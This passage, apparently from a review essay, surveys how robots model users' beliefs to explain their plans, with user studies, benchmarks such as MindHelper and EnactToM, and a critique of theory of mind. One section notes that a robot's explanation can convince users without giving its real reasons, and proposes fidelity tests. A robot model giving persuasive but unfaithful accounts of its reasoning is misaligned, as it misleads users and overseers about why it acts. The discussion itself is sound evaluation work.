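The third step is to repeat the estimate. The tester can fit the model separately to trips from odd and even days, and can also run the program several times on the same data. If those runs give different answers, the computation is unreliable, as it was for the highway drivers whose changes in planning depth had a reliability of at most 0.28 between runs. If the runs agree but odd and even days don't, there are too few trips, or the program is measuring something that varies from day to day. Some estimates should change, such as the estimate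 of what a user believes is in the refrigerator after the user opens it and finds it empty. A stable estimate can also be wrong, because a program that assumes the wrong discount factor will make the same error every time.

Once the user model has passed these checks, the tester can test the explanations. Before the robot explains anything, the tester asks the user where they expect the robot to go for a cold drink. The user model should have predicted the answer. If the user already expected the robot to go to the pantry, they didn't need the explanation it was about to give.

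After the explanation, the tester asks again, preferably about a new situation, because someone who has just heard "I'm going to the pantry because the refrigerator is empty" can repeat "pantry" without understanding the reason. For example, the tester can ask where the robot will go tomorrow, after somebody has put cold cans in the refrigerator. A user who still says "the pantry" has learned where the robot goes but not why. If the user's expectation for today's trip doesn't change either, the robot chose the wrong facts or the user couldn't work out what followed from them. Some participants should get only the later question, since the earlier one may itself prompt people to think.

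The last step tests whether the user model improves the explanations. A fair way to do this is to give half the participants the explanation the robot chose for them, and the other half one it chose for somebody else. Both groups then hear explanations of the same length and quality, and only the match to the listener differs. If both groups predict the robot's behaviour equally well, the user model has added nothing, even if everybody understands more than before.

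This comparison needs about 150 people in each group if 60% of users correctly predict what the robot will do after an explanation made for somebody else, and 75% do after one made for them. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### What studies with people have found

The main user studies cover only parts of this procedure, and most are much smaller. In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation in a mock search and rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building plans a route, while a human commander outside has a map made before the disaster, which doesn't show the rubble.

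In the first of two experiments, 22 people played the robot and marked changes on the commander's map to justify 12 routes. The researchers asked 12 participants only to show that the route was correct and optimal, and these participants mostly marked every difference between their map and the commander's. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the shortest complete explanation, which is what the algorithm looks for. So people can explain this way, but they don't seem to do it unless asked to be brief. Participants were also more convinced that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the cost of the route with the cost of alternatives.

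In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation, and players with more points received more money. Those who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly. They also noticed when an explanation was incomplete, and tended not to call a route optimal if the explanation showed only that it would work. These answers are better evidence of understanding than a satisfaction rating, because participants had to use the explanation to make a decision.

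However, the study had no comparison group without explanations. The researchers also gave each commander the outdated map, so the robot's user model was correct by design, and the experiment didn't test whether the robot could estimate one. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased, but the study didn't test whether they relied on it more.

The experiment also gives some idea of how well a robot can avoid questions by doing what the user expects. Participants asked for an explanation considerably less often when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed these requests to caution, since participants believed they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route, and to the difficulty of finding the best route unaided. The robot had fewer questions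 to answer when it took the expected routes, but their average cost was 16, compared with 5.5 for the routes it preferred.

Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, estimated users' intentions from their behaviour and also measured performance. Participants worked with a robot in a video game to make and serve two orders of apple juice. The robot compared each player's movements with those it would expect for each possible subtask. When the probability that the player was doing their part of the robot's plan fell below a threshold, the robot showed the player both partners' current goals and actions, with pictures of what each action would change. The robot did not try to work out why the player had departed from the plan, so the user model determined when the robot explained but not which reason it gave.

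Ten people played with this robot, ten with a robot that explained whenever the player had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, and seven with a robot that never explained. The comparison with the timer comes close to the last step of the test, because the timer needs no user model. The three groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to finish the first order ($p = 0.152$) or the second ($p = 0.658$). Gao and colleagues nevertheless report that the user-model group finished the first order faster than the group without explanations ($p = 0.044$), though not significantly faster than the timer group ($p = 0.120$). Such follow-up comparisons are weak evidence when the overall test finds no significant difference.

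The ratings were clearer. Participants found the robot with the user model more helpful than either of the others and thought their team worked more efficiently with it. The study may underestimate the benefit of explanations, because Gao and colleagues excluded two participants who received no explanations, got completely lost and never finished.

Angelopoulos and colleagues studied false beliefs by having 110 people use their toy-tidying robot online. Participants saw where the ball and the bear were, then fog hid the room and the toys swapped places. The robot asked whether to start on the left or the right. Two of its four versions told participants that somebody had moved the toys, and one of these also asked what to do next. The other two didn't mention the swap. One of them followed the participant's choice and said it was picking up the object they had suggested, although it was now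 the wrong toy. The other ignored the choice.

Participants gave higher transparency scores to both robots that mentioned the swap. These scores combined how well participants understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it behaved as they expected. The most complete version, which accounted for both the belief and the choice, did not score significantly higher than the version that accounted for the belief alone. Trust differed significantly only between the belief-only version and the version that accounted for neither.

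These results show that people like being told when something has changed, but they are poor evidence for the user model. The better-rated robots gave their users more information, and a robot that always announced moved objects would have said much the same thing without inferring anyone's beliefs. The researchers also relied on participants' ratings of how well the robot had helped them understand the changes, and didn't test where participants then thought the toys were.

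Ratings can rise even when a robot only appears to model its user. *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* compared three robot characters in a maze task and found that the one that mimicked theory of mind influenced both people's decisions and their trust. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, a hidden person simulated this behaviour. They describe a similar setup in a sushi-making study, where people who didn't know about a change recovered much sooner if the robot gave them information. Performance improved, but because a person was operating the robot, the result only shows what a very good user model might achieve.

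In the studies so far, the robot explained a plan it had already chosen or, at most, adjusted the plan to what the user did. *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment* (Yuan et al., 2022) criticises this as one-way communication, because the user's input affects what the robot explains but rarely what it decides. In the paper's scout exploration game, the robot also learns what the user values and changes its own priorities to match. *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an article from BIGAI, a research institute involved in the work, reports that the robot's values matched the user's as early as 25% of the way into the game, and that users had an accurate idea of the robot's values by about halfway.

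This result is about understanding, but the explanations may not fully account for it. A user who assumed that the robot shared their values would also become accurate about the robot's values once it had adopted theirs. Measuring how much the explanations contributed requires comparing users who received different amounts of explanation. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) cites Yuan and colleagues' study as evidence that robots' explanations sometimes fail to improve understanding or decisions.

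### Whether an explanation gives the robot's real reasons

These studies all examine how explanations affect users, but an explanation can be convincing without giving the real reason for what the robot did. Bauer and colleagues assessed eight studies of robots and theory of mind, including those by Yuan and Angelopoulos, against seven criteria from a general framework for evaluating explainable AI. None of the eight met the criterion of fidelity, which requires an explanation to match the system's actual reasoning, or that of coverage, which requires the system to be able to explain every relevant case.

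The scoring was crude. A study met the criteria for brevity and plausibility simply by including an evaluation with people. It met two more, which concern whether explanations stay the same in similar situations, by having at least 100 participants, although a large sample doesn't show that they do. We can therefore learn very little from which criteria a study met. The finding on fidelity is more useful, because it reflects something the researchers didn't examine at all. Angelopoulos and colleagues did inspect their program's estimates in two scenarios, but the robot's sentences came from a script, and checking whether they matched the estimates would require a separate test.

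A tester can easily check a planning robot's explanation by changing the fact it cites and letting the robot plan again. If the robot says it is going to the pantry because the refrigerator is empty, the tester puts a cold can in the refrigerator. If the robot still goes to the pantry, it must have had another sufficient reason, such as an instruction to use up the old bottles. The robot may have had both reasons, so the tester should remove each one separately and then both together.

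Model reconciliation needs this test too. It uses only facts from the robot's own model, but it selects the ones that would make the plan look best to the user, which may not be the facts that determined the plan. The question about tomorrow's trip can also expose this problem, as long as the tester compares the user's answer with what the robot does. A user who understood the explanation perfectly will predict that the robot will go to the refrigerator, but it will go to the pantry.

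### Acting on a person's false belief

A robot could rely on a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, to model its user. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models can help a person who is mistaken. In one of its 590 simulated household scenarios, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves the room. David moves the apple to the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and starts searching for it. The model is given the video and has to write out what the robot should do. The correct answer is to open the refrigerator and bring her the apple. About two-thirds of the scenarios concern false beliefs, and the rest concern goals that the person hasn't stated.

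GPT-4o's answers contained 2.9% of the steps in the reference solutions. A small model that the researchers trained on such scenarios scored 15.4%, and nine trained people scored 26.3%. The low human score suggests that the measure rejects many sensible solutions. For instance, telling Alice where the apple is would help her as much as the reference solution. GPT-4o's score fell to 0.8% when it had to name the actions without first describing what it saw and what the people believed and wanted.

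In these tests the video ends when the person needs help, so the model doesn't have to work out when to step in. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) removed this hint in *MindHelper*. Their robot watches the scene as it unfolds and has to decide when to help. It should say and do nothing while Alice is busy with something else, even though she is wrong about where the apple is, and help once the mistake stops her from finding it. The table shows how often different systems stepped in at the right time when somebody needed help, stayed silent throughout when nobody did, and completed the task.

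| System | Stepped in when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MindClaw (the researchers' system) | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

The high scores for silence are misleading. OneThinker did nothing in any episode, so it got a perfect score for silence and an average of 50% over the first two columns. A test of when to explain therefore has to report cases that call for an explanation separately from cases that call for silence, because a low rate of unnecessary explanations might only mean that the robot rarely speaks.

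MindClaw keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. Without the table, it completed none of the tasks, which is direct evidence that writing down a person's beliefs can help a robot act on them. A set of rules learned from earlier successes and failures also mattered. When the researchers removed those rules instead, the completion rate fell to 3.1%.

Knowing what somebody believes may not be enough to coordinate with them. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents household tasks in which each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew. On the harder tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered an average of 45% of the questions about their partners correctly. In 37 of the 40 failures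 the researchers examined, the problem was coordination. In one case, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. A household robot would make the same mistake if it told the user that the refrigerator was empty only after the user had walked there.

The gap between knowing and acting is less consistent than the main result suggests. On the standard tasks, Google's Gemini-Pro was better at acting than at reporting beliefs. It completed 39% of its attempts but answered only 28% of the questions correctly. The researchers generated the harder tasks mostly from examples that leading models had failed, so the low completion rates were partly intended. The partners were AI agents, and people might have asked for the missing information or worked around it.

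All three benchmarks use simulated homes, and stronger models have appeared since the researchers ran these tests. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

### The case against modelling minds

*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) questions whether robots should rely so heavily on inferring mental states. Most work on social robots assumes that hidden thoughts cause behaviour and give it its meaning, that understanding people means inferring those thoughts, and that an observer can do this from the outside. Jung argues that these assumptions hold in only some social situations. For example, whether a hand raised in a corridor counts as a greeting depends partly on how the other person responds. Jung draws on conversation analysis, which studies how people make sense of each other turn by turn, and concludes that people usually keep adjusting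 to one another until the interaction makes sense to everyone involved.

A robot built on this idea would use each action partly to test how the user reacts. It would start towards the pantry and watch the user. If the user frowned, it could stop and open the refrigerator to show that it was empty, and if they still looked puzzled, it could try something else. It would need to be good at noticing and repairing misunderstandings, but it wouldn't need an estimate of the user's beliefs. Jung credits theory of mind with major advances in robotics, but he predicts that it will reach a plateau as robots meet a wider range of social situations.

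Besch and colleagues developed a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that uses very little modelling to explain why it can't do something. It waits for the user to ask, then checks whether it knows that kind of object, whether it can see one, and whether something is blocking the action. The user can reply "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the robot corrects its records. In 40 test episodes, each run three times, it correctly explained every case in which it couldn't find an object and 79% of those in which something was blocking an action. Many of the errors came from unclear names. For example, the robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary raised the 79% to 92%. These figures measure whether the explanations were correct. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find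 them helpful.

One reply to Jung is that robots like these still have a user model, though a very small one. Besch and colleagues say that their robot "implicitly estimates a human model" when it works out what the user expected it to see. A robot that responds to a frown also has to decide what to do next, and the frown could mean that the user expected a cold can, thinks the pantry is off limits or has just remembered an appointment. The robot could eventually find the right response by trying one after another, but it would find it sooner with a rough estimate of which is most likely to be right.

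One of Jung's examples also supports this reply. He cites 2016 work on self-driving cars by Sadigh and colleagues as a success for modelling social dynamics instead of internal states. But Angelopoulos and colleagues describe Sadigh's approach as inverse reinforcement learning, which means the car estimates an internal state, what the human driver wants. Jung values this work because the car learns by taking part in traffic, and that is compatible with a user model. A robot can choose probing actions by how much it expects them to reveal, then use Bayes' rule to learn from the person's response.

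Jung's criticism of passive observation is harder to answer. In many of the experiments behind inverse planning, a program or a person watches somebody without ever interacting with them. The failures in EnactToM also fit his view, since agents that could often say what their partners knew still told them things too late or told the wrong partner. A robot with an accurate user model would still have to learn when to speak and how to recover when it is misunderstood.

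None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same task, so the choice has to depend on what each one needs. Responding as things happen works best when the user is present, can easily speak or gesture, and loses little if the robot makes a mistake at first. It also suits visitors whose habits the robot has never seen, and activities such as handing over a cup or passing in a corridor, where timing matters more than the user's beliefs about the kitchen.

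An explicit model is more useful when the user won't react in time or won't know there is anything to ask. If the user is standing in the kitchen, the robot can set off for the pantry and answer "It's empty" when they ask. But a user who is upstairs, planning to grab a cold can on the way to work, has no reason to ask, and the robot can warn them only if it has some idea of what they believe. An explicit model also gives the user something to inspect and correct.
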